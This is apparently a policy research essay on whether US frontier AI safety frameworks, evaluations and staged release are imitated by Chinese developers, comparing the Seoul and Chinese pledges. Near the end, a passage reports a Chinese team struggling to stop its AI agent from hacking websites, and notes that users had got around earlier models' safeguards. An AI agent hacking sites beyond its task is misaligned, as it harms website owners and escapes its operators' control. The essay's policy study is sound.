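# Do US frontier AI safety practices spread to Chinese developers by imitation?

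## Which US safety practices could be copied, and who in China would copy them?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Frontier AI safety practices are the steps developers take to keep these models from causing severe harm, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting outside human control. Most of these practices developed in the United States from 2023 onward, largely as voluntary company policy.

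Chinese companies also build highly capable models, and neither US law nor US companies' promises require them to take safety measures in China. They may still adopt US safety practices, and if they do so because US developers went first, a US safety measure also reduces risk from companies it doesn't bind.

### Five practices

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for which dangerous capabilities it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a typical example, sets a "High" threshold for a model that can give a novice with basic technical training real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches this threshold until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A further threshold, "Critical", covers among other things a model that would let an expert develop a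 highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight.

A threshold is only useful if someone measures whether a model has crossed it. Dangerous-capability evaluations do this by testing whether a model could help with serious harm or act outside human control. METR reports that Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks, and separately measured how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate.

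Developers usually report such results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. In its card for deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats".

In a third-party evaluation, a body other than the developer runs the safety test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, looks for such evaluations when it grades AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because OpenAI works with a diverse set of outside testers.

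Staged release means giving a model first to a limited group, and to everyone only after further checks. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their own code. The programme began with about 50 partners. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations. In October it moved to three tiers of access, which security professionals apply for.

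The practices available to copy are unfinished. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks and judged many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

The frameworks also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, and not all the changes made it more cautious. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. A Chinese company looking for an American example of such a pledge in 2026 would find a weaker one than in 2023.

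### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies made the first joint pledge, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for biological, cyber and other risks. They also agreed to report publicly what their systems could and could not do. The pledge contained no thresholds and no plan for what to do if a test revealed a danger.

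Two months later, on 19 September 2023, Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties required precautions to rising "AI Safety Levels". The policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning destruction on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic 2023). Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own frameworks.

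The practice became international in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Nine of the sixteen were American and one was Chinese, the Beijing start-up Zhipu AI, now better known abroad as Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, among the signatories.

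Britain and South Korea, not the United States, brokered the Seoul text, but it clearly draws on the White House's 2023 pledge. The White House had consulted twenty governments about that pledge, including Britain and South Korea but not China. All seven companies that signed the pledge in 2023 also signed the Seoul text in 2024. Some of the wording is identical. Both documents commit companies to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" (the learned numbers that make up a model).

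So "US practice" often reaches China inside an international document, and a Chinese company can adopt it without appearing to follow the US government. Under the Seoul text, each company consults its own "home government" where appropriate, which for Zhipu means the Chinese government. This makes it harder to credit the United States with what happens next, because American companies supplied much of the content but British and Korean diplomats brought it to a Chinese signatory.

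### The Chinese developers and the bodies around them

Nine Chinese companies are the main potential imitators. Four are large internet firms: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; Tencent, which owns WeChat; ByteDance, which developed TikTok; and Baidu, which runs China's main search engine. The other five are younger and build little besides AI: DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

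Their leaders know the American debate. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a yearly review by a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, describes a conference in June 2024 at which Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model having its own intentions and Zhipu's chief executive pointed to the company's Seoul signature. Zhipu and MiniMax now also describe AI safety to investors in their stock-listing documents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*.

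Many of these developers publish their models with open weights, which means anyone can download a model's parameters and run or alter them. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems this way.

Frameworks and system cards work as well for open-weight models as for closed ones, but staged release works only until the weights are published. After that, the developer can neither withdraw the model nor control who uses it. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared also include measures against the theft of weights, which serve no purpose once the weights are public. A Chinese company that releases open weights could therefore adopt a framework and publish system cards with little effect on its business, but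 to copy Anthropic's handling of Mythos it would have to withhold the weights, at least for a time.

Several official and semi-official bodies stand between these companies and any foreign example:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and decides which generative AI services may open to the public.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that writes about AI risk and also tests models.
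- The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) works closely with CAICT. In December 2024 it announced that 17 Chinese companies had signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, the nearest domestic counterpart to the Seoul pledges.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards against which companies test their services.

CAICT matters most for third-party evaluation. It launched a safety benchmark with AIIA in April 2024, mainly about content and data security but with a few questions on topics such as hostility to humanity and hazardous chemicals. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the translation newsletter ChinAI, reports that companies can now register for CAICT's AI safety assessments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that a new standards group on AI safety has a vice-chair from CAICT. At the group's first meeting,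 its chair, Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, called for anticipating frontier risks.

None of these bodies is solely in charge of frontier AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the police, the security services, the foreign ministry and the army among the other institutions with a stake in it. It also describes a similar problem in Washington, where no agency is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions.

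### What registration already requires

China had binding rules for generative AI before any company had published a safety framework. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023, a month before Anthropic's policy. They apply to anyone who offers a text, image, audio or video generator to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the result as a "dual filing", in which the provider files the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and the generative service with the Administration's provincial office.

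In practice this comes close to a licence. The company tests its model against a bank of questions, then gives regulators access to the model before launch so that they can check the results. Concordia AI reports that both the provincial and the national office must approve. By the end of 2024, 302 services had passed. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's official notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that only call an already approved model had gone through a lighter local registration.

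The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard in force since 1 November 2025, requires providers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 types of risk, refreshed every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Providers must also use at least 500 questions to check that the model refuses what it should, and another 500 to check that it does not refuse acceptable questions, including ordinary ones about China's political system and history. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft the standard, so these companies know what a pre-release safety test involves.

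But they know it for a different set of dangers. The 31 risks cover subversion, separatism, pornography, nine kinds of discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The list includes promoting terrorism and endangering national security, but not helping to make weapons, hacking computers or escaping human control. An earlier TC260 document, from February 2024, advised providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical attack, but gave no concrete tests for these.

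The measures also exempt research and development that never reaches the public in mainland China, and they have no rule on publishing model weights. Chinese registration begins when a model is offered as a public service, whereas an American framework like OpenAI's can require safeguards during training.

Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for Concordia AI, pointed out that regulators could extend the same system to frontier risks, for example by adding a biological-weapons test to the self-assessment. A Chinese developer that starts testing for weapons risks may therefore be following OpenAI, or it may be preparing for a future requirement from its own regulator. Domestic rules already explain part of what outsiders observe. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute attributed the ratings of Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than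 to the companies' own safety leadership.

### Four degrees of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from signing a commitment to cancelling a launch. A four-step scale separates these cases, with an American example of each step from Anthropic.

| Step | What counts | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A public pledge | White House commitments, July 2023 |
| Documents | A published safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 |
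| Tests | Published results of dangerous-capability evaluations | Biological-risk tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Conduct | A release delayed or changed because of risk | Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |

The scale covers only the kinds of severe harm the frameworks address. Otherwise, every registered Chinese chatbot would rank near the top, because its developer had to test it and get approval before launch.

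The lower steps take little effort. A company can sign a pledge without changing its daily work, a pattern that scholars of organisations call decoupling. Holding back a finished model costs revenue and lets competitors catch up, so conduct is much better evidence that a company takes a practice seriously. Companies can also skip a step, for example by publishing test results without a framework, or return to a lower one, as American companies did when they retreated from pause pledges.

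The question is whether US adoption moves Chinese developers up this scale, and how far. A Chinese framework or delayed release is not enough to show this by itself, because the company might have done the same thing even if no American company had gone first.

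## How closely do the Chinese commitments of December 2024 follow the Seoul pledges?

The AI Safety Commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 are only promises, the lowest of the four degrees of adoption. But their full wording is public, so readers can check which parts of the Seoul text the Chinese drafters kept, changed or left out.

### From Seoul to Beijing

Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies for signatures before the summit, because a pledge without developers from the world's second AI power would be of limited use. Only Zhipu signed. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, cautions that the others did not necessarily stay away for lack of interest.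 He doesn't name the companies or give their reasons.

Seven months later, CAICT (the industry ministry's think tank) and the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) presented a domestic pledge. The alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists seven of the nine main potential imitators as signatories: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot and StepFun are not on the list. The other ten signatories include Huawei, the start-up 01.AI, the antivirus company 360, the facial-recognition company Megvii and the mobile operator China Mobile.

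The Chinese commitments apply to AI models in general, while the Seoul pledges cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

### The two texts side by side

The Seoul text consists of a list of eight "current best practices" and eight numbered paragraphs, mostly about risk thresholds and accountability. The list repeats all eight headings of the American pledge of July 2023, in the same order and mostly in the same words. The full text of that pledge is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

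The Chinese text has six commitments. They match the Seoul text as follows:

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | "Designate leader responsible for AI safety and security" |
| Testing | "internal and external red-teaming" | "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update" |
| Security | "protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | "safeguard the security of training data and operational data" |
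| Transparency | "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations" |
| Research | "research on societal risks" | "frontier safety and security research" |
| Public problems | "help address the world's greatest challenges" | "addressing the most pressing challenges faced by society" |
| Open source | Nothing | "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" |
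| Stopping point | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Nothing |

The Chinese commitments are close to the Seoul pledges on governance. Signatories to both promise to manage risk over the whole life of a model and to make particular people responsible for doing so. The Chinese clause is more specific about organisation, since each company must name a leader for AI safety and set up a specialised team. The Seoul signatories can choose their own structure, but they must fund it properly.

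The two texts are less alike on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Both groups of companies promise it, and the Chinese signatories extend it to updates as well as new releases. But at Seoul, companies promised to look for "severe and novel threats", and the American pledge that phrase was based on listed biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The Chinese signatories instead give priority to testing a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise by checking that its medical chatbot gives sound advice, without testing whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. Singer describes both pledges as promising red-teaming to identify severe threats, which is accurate for Seoul but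 overstates the Chinese commitment. The Chinese signatories also do not promise to bring in outside testers.

The texts are most similar on transparency. Both sets of companies promise to tell the public what a model can do, what its limitations are and where it should be used. The Seoul signatories also agreed to explain publicly how they carry out their commitments, to give governments details too sensitive to publish, and to describe what part outsiders play in assessing their risks. The Chinese companies make a vaguer promise to disclose their "safety and security governance measures".

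The two groups of companies make different security promises. The Seoul signatories promise to guard unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees. The Chinese signatories promise to guard training data against poisoning (the planting of corrupted examples), encrypt business secrets and user data, and run regular penetration tests on the hardware and software their systems depend on. They also promise emergency procedures, but make no commitment on model weights. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why a pledge on AI *anquan* has two clauses on ordinary information security.

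The only hint of a model escaping human control is in the research clause, where the Chinese companies promise to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and in "embodied intelligence", which mostly means robots. The Seoul text doesn't mention either of these new kinds of product.

### No thresholds, and no deadline

The two sets of commitments differ most on the core of the Seoul text, which is the thresholds for intolerable risk and the promise to stop if no safeguard can keep a model below them. The Seoul signatories also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close their models were to crossing them.

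The Chinese text has no equivalent provision. The closest is a promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". A company could define its baseline as a dangerous capability and halt when a model reached it, but the clause doesn't link baselines to severe harm, require companies to publish them, or set any consequence for crossing them.

The Chinese companies also didn't promise to publish a safety framework. Concordia AI pointed out that the Seoul signatories' deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025, while the Chinese commitments had no timeline. The Chinese commitments also omit three smaller Seoul items: labels for AI-generated images and sound, the sharing of safety information between companies, and incentives for outsiders who report flaws.

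The open-source clause is the most interesting Chinese addition. Most Seoul signatories were Western companies, several of which keep their best models closed, and the Seoul text covers the protection of weights only until their release. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a promise of "appropriate safety measures" at release fills a gap in the Seoul text. But the promise is vague, because the clause doesn't specify which measures would be appropriate or whether they could include keeping a dangerous model's weights private.

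### Singer's case for direct inspiration

Singer's article of 28 January 2025 makes the main argument that the Chinese text was a copy. Singer sees good reason to believe the Chinese commitments were "directly inspired by Seoul", because the specific commitments are so similar and the language is "sometimes identical".

He also argues that the December commitments fit a pattern. In his view, a governance idea gains lasting legitimacy in China if officials can trace it to Chinese roots, so China often launches a domestic project, phrased in the Communist Party's vocabulary, shortly before it joins an international one. He cites 2023, when China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from the first international AI summit, in Britain. If the pattern held, the December commitments would be a step towards the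 Seoul pledges, and more Chinese companies might sign those pledges in Paris.

On 7 February 2025, ten days after Singer's article and just before the Paris summit, the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list along with two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Both Chinese companies had already signed the domestic text, as Singer's pattern would suggest.

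"Domestic first" is a plausible habit, but of the 16 Chinese companies that had signed only the domestic text, 14 did not go on to sign the Seoul pledges. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the 14, and the official page of the UK and Republic of Korea governments lists no additions after that day. Zhipu had signed in the opposite order, Seoul first. The Bletchley example is also weaker than it looks. President Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at China's Belt and Road Forum, and the date of that forum may explain the timing just as well as a plan to act before Bletchley.

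### What the shared wording can prove

Much of the overlap would exist even if the drafters had never read the Seoul text, because almost any organisation that manages risk puts someone in charge and tests its products before selling them. CAICT also had its own material to draw on. According to its report on governing AI risk, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), it published an "AI risk management system" through AIIA in December 2023, five months before Seoul. The same report discusses the US government's risk management framework and an international standard for managing AI, either of which could have supplied the governance clause.

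Translation could also make the two pledges look more alike than they are, since a translator who knew the Seoul text may have borrowed its phrases. The "identical language" Singer describes is in English, but the AIIA commitments are a Chinese initiative, and their English version serves foreign readers. The two versions can differ. In the revised edition of July 2025, which the Chinese security site Secrss (2025) reprinted in both languages, the Chinese text calls such pledges key to winning the trust of society, while the English text refers to "the trust of the international community".

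The transparency clause passes this test. In Chinese, companies promise to "publicly disclose the model's functions, applicable fields and limitations" (公开披露模型的功能、适用领域以及局限性). This wording is, if anything, closer than the English version is to the American promise to "publicly report" the same three things.

The order of the clauses also suggests imitation. After an opening clause on governance, the Chinese text covers red-teaming, security, public reporting, research and the use of AI for social problems. The American list of 2023 and the Seoul list of best practices cover these subjects in the same order. Part of this order is natural, because a company tests a model before it reports on it. The shared final item is harder to explain by chance, because using AI to solve society's problems isn't a safety measure, and someone drafting a safety pledge from scratch would have little reason to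 finish with it. The best counterargument is that "AI for good" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy, so a Chinese drafter might have ended with it anyway.

Singer is probably right that the drafters had a foreign model in mind, but it is less certain that the model was Seoul. The Chinese wording is closer to the White House pledge on two points. The White House text has "society's greatest challenges" where Seoul has "the world's", and its research clause mentions bias and discrimination, which the Seoul list omits. CAICT knew both documents, since its report describes them and counts 16 signatories to the White House pledge by November 2024. But Chinese regulators already make companies test for discrimination, so the drafters may have taken that word from domestic rules.

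Which of the two documents the drafter used matters little to the question of US influence, because the distinctive overlap comes from the best-practice list, which Americans wrote first. An American pledge from July 2023 therefore seems to have reached 17 Chinese companies, in altered form, within a year and a half. The newer American practice, a framework with thresholds, did not spread with it. Shared wording does not show why the companies signed, or whether they would have promised much the same without a foreign example.

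### Why the thresholds dropped out

CAICT clearly knew what the Chinese pledge left out. In its report from the same month, it told Chinese readers that the 16 Seoul signatories had promised to set "risk thresholds" and to pause development and deployment when the risk was too great. The report used the ordinary Chinese word for threshold, 阈值 (*yuzhi*), while the Chinese pledge uses a softer word, 基线 (*jixian*), or baseline. Zhipu, which signed both texts, had already accepted the stricter version in Seoul. The gap therefore counts as selective copying, because people who knew the whole Seoul text took the parts that demanded least of companies.

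Singer attributes the gap to economic policy. China wants AI to drive growth, and its government is anxious not to seem to be overregulating after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years. Red lines could look too restrictive. A later Carnegie Endowment study (2025) broadly supports this explanation. It finds that Chinese leaders have signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority is innovation for growth.

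This inference is reasonable, but Singer offers it only as a possible explanation and cites no drafter who confirms it. In its December report, CAICT also advises organisations to postpone or cancel the deployment of an AI system if a high-priority risk has a large effect on a particular use and they cannot soon reduce it. This is much weaker than the Seoul promise because it is only advice, concerns particular uses and doesn't cover development. But it does show that the idea of stopping a launch was acceptable in a ministry think tank.

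Individual companies could still commit to thresholds. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul text, which includes thresholds, two months after they signed the domestic one. Any objection was to putting thresholds in a document for the whole industry, backed by an alliance that the industry ministry, MIIT, guides. The mix of signatories suggests a more ordinary reason for leaving thresholds out, one compatible with Singer's. A threshold for helping to build biological weapons means little to a mobile operator, and AIIA needed a text that all 17 companies could sign.

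### Later rounds, 2025 and 2026

CAICT revised the pledge within eight months. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, presented the new version on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions. The new version appeared in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

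The first five commitments did not change, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The sixth now includes a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI observes that the drafters did not define these risks. In his own remarks at the conference, Yu was more specific and warned of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A new seventh commitment, to exchange experience on risk with foreign counterparts, fills part of the gap on information sharing.

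The same edit removed the passage about agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which was the Chinese commitments' only reference to loss of control. The revision was closer to the Seoul pledges on misuse but still had no thresholds.

DeepSeek's part in this round is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described the company as "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. That would be an important retreat, given DeepSeek's standing among Chinese developers. But the text that Secrss reprinted has no list of companies, so DeepSeek's absence from it tells us little. Concordia AI found that a new website from CAICT and AIIA showed five companies joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The five were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None of them is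 a leading developer of frontier models. The evidence fits better with DeepSeek having signed once and not taken part in the relaunch than with it having withdrawn its promise.

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on AI agent safety, again led by AIIA, Concordia AI reports. The topic has a clear domestic history, as AIIA and CAICT were already holding workshops in late 2024 on dangers such as cyberattacks carried out by agents. The Seoul text does not cover agents. At AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February, MIIT official Gan Xiaobin called for stronger industry self-regulation, according to *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. AIIA had 1,439 member organisations by then, so the signatories of its safety pledges are a very small minority.

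A different body, the China Internet Association, followed in July 2026 with a pact on how AI agents collect and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies signed it, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Chinese industry bodies often use joint pledges, so a new one is not in itself a sign of foreign influence. The two rounds of 2026 dealt with products that Chinese companies were then bringing to market.

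Meanwhile, the original pledge had gained some recognition abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, highlighted the 17 companies' voluntary commitments, according to China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. Such recognition is useful to companies that want foreign customers, and they can get it without accepting a threshold.

### From pledge to regulation

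A voluntary Chinese pledge can matter more than its wording suggests, because the government may later turn it into law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry self-discipline pledge. According to Singer, these became the foundation of China's binding rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online. He suggests that the 2024 commitments could foreshadow regulation in the same way.

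If he is right, imitation could have a much larger effect later, because a phrase borrowed from an American pledge would start as a promise by 17 companies and become a duty for every provider in China. But the two earlier cases are a limited precedent. Both concerned online content, which Chinese regulators already controlled closely for their own reasons, and they may have used AIIA's drafts because these suited a decision they had already made. We also can't tell from two successes how many AIIA documents never influenced regulation. The alliance published 13 research reports and 58 technical specifications in 2025 alone, according to SESEC.

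A law based on the December 2024 commitments would require companies to have a safety team, red-team their models before release and publish the models' limitations. It would require them to stop work on a model that had become too dangerous only if regulators added the thresholds themselves.

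## By what routes can a US practice reach a Chinese developer?

The people who drafted the Chinese commitments clearly knew the foreign pledges, but that doesn't tell us why a company would act on them. Political scientists have studied the same problem with governments, and they call it diffusion when one government's policy choice depends on what other governments chose earlier. In *Introduction*, which opens a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) start by assuming that each government decides independently, then ask what evidence would overturn that assumption. They distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

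### Four mechanisms

In coercion, a powerful country uses penalties or rewards to make a weaker one adopt a policy. A researcher who suspects coercion has to identify the country or body applying the pressure, show that it wanted this particular policy, and find out how it applied the pressure. If the International Monetary Fund forced a policy on its borrowers, for example, the countries that depend most on its loans should be the ones that adopt it.

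Competition spreads a policy between equals when a government adopts it because its rivals are using it to win investment or export customers. One study found that developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their main competitors had signed.

Learning means changing one's beliefs because of evidence from elsewhere, so adoption should follow measurable success. But learners can draw the wrong lesson. Another of the studies looked at rich countries that cut public-sector jobs in the 1980s and 1990s. It found that their governments responded strongly to signs that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted signs that larger public sectors helped it.

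Emulation is adopting a practice because respected or leading peers have it, without first checking that it works. Practices often spread this way through expert communities, and countries may adopt a norm long before they can implement it. For example, many developing countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

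Learning and imitation are the hardest mechanisms to tell apart. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate them by studying antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They describe a learner as looking at an action and its results, and an imitator as looking at who did it. Someone who sees another person burn a hand on a stove and keeps away has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. They measured imitation by whether a city followed its nearest larger neighbour. They found evidence of all four mechanisms, but imitation was shorter-lived than the others. Larger cities imitated less and learned more than smaller ones.

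American cities are a long way from Chinese AI companies. Still, the four mechanisms should leave different traces there too:

| Mechanism | Why a Chinese developer would adopt a US practice | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Leading American developers have it | Copied wording and structure, soon after the original, with no interest in results |
| Learning | American experience shows that it works | Citations of American tests or incidents, and changes that follow them |
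| Competition | Rivals win customers or investors with it | Exporters adopt first and their competitors follow |
| Coercion | The US government threatens a penalty | Adoption only under threat, mainly by the most exposed companies |

These traces can overlap. Shipan and Volden acknowledge that a city can both learn from a neighboring city's smoking ban and worry about the ban's economic effects. Likewise, a Chinese company may publish an English system card because it admires OpenAI, wants foreign customers, or both.

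### Similar on paper

Sociologists' best-known explanation of why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other is a 1983 article by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, which describes three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as funders. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy their competitors. Normative pressure grows as a field becomes a profession and its staff move between employers. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts the article's history.

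All three affected WNET, a New York public television station that lost much of its government funding in the 1980s. Its consultants replaced small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, which made the station look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell wrote that such consultants spread a few organisational models across the country, and compared them to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went.

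Uncertainty encourages copying, and much about frontier AI safety is uncertain. Nobody has shown how much testing is enough, so a Chinese developer with no method of its own has good reason to start from OpenAI's or METR's.

But a Chinese developer may resemble a US one only in its documents. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt structures that society considers proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. Where results are hard to measure, organisations protect themselves by decoupling the formal structure from daily activity. Their example is hospitals, which "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Organisations in one industry therefore tend to have similar formal structures but may differ widely in practice. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards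 of trustees often accept credentials at face value.

Catastrophe prevention is especially hard to measure because success means that nothing happens. A customer can't easily distinguish a safety framework that works from one that is only for show. Signs of decoupling, a gap between formal policy and actual practice, would include a framework without published tests, or tests that never affect a release. Decoupling need not be cynical. Meyer and Rowan observed that people who publicly commit to a formal structure also commit themselves to making things work out of public view, so a framework that starts with no effect on a developer's work could gain one later.

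### What Chinese staff read

The simplest route is for staff at Chinese developers to directly read the frameworks, system cards and test methods that American developers and evaluators publish in English. The best evidence that they do comes from two visits by foreigners in 2026.

In the spring, a group of American and British AI writers spent nine days visiting companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud. One of them described the trip in *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published in China Chatbot, a newsletter on Chinese AI. A researcher who trained AI agents said they took some of their cues on safety from Western institutions like METR. A developer in charge of a company's agents, possibly the same person, said the main difficulty was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had built its own internal safety framework and also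 drawn on METR's work.

This small piece of evidence is important because it concerns how a team works rather than what a company signs. It looks more like learning than emulation, since the team had an agent that misbehaved and went looking for methods to deal with it. Chinese rules don't seem to have prompted the work. Technicians had been dealing with the problem for months, and the Cyberspace Administration issued its opinions on agents after the trip.

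The newsletter's author warns that the hosts were trying to make a good impression, and mentioning METR is an easy way to do that with Western visitors. The group also met only a few people at each company. Technicians it met at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when the company had so little computing power.

Chinese developers pay close attention to Silicon Valley. The visitors met technicians who built their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even though it is blocked in China. China Chatbot notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began hiring language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. But a company can copy an American product without copying the safety work behind it.

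The second visitor was Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes a meeting with the senior leaders of a large technology company, including its general counsel and its head of AI security. They told him the company runs an AI agent that surveys and reports on the American AI safety debate every day. They also insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons.

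Labenz names neither the company nor the people, so others can't check the story. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, though he paid for the trip himself. The daily report makes it unlikely that this company failed to adopt an American practice because it hadn't heard of it. But the report doesn't show that anyone acts on it, and a general counsel might want one simply to anticipate foreign regulation.

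### Learning the opposite lesson

American experience can also make a Chinese developer less cautious. Labenz suspects that some Chinese start-ups reason as Meta did when it released the weights of its Llama models. OpenAI or Anthropic had already offered a model of similar ability for about a year, users had found ways around its safeguards, and no disaster had followed, so releasing a comparable open model seemed safe enough.

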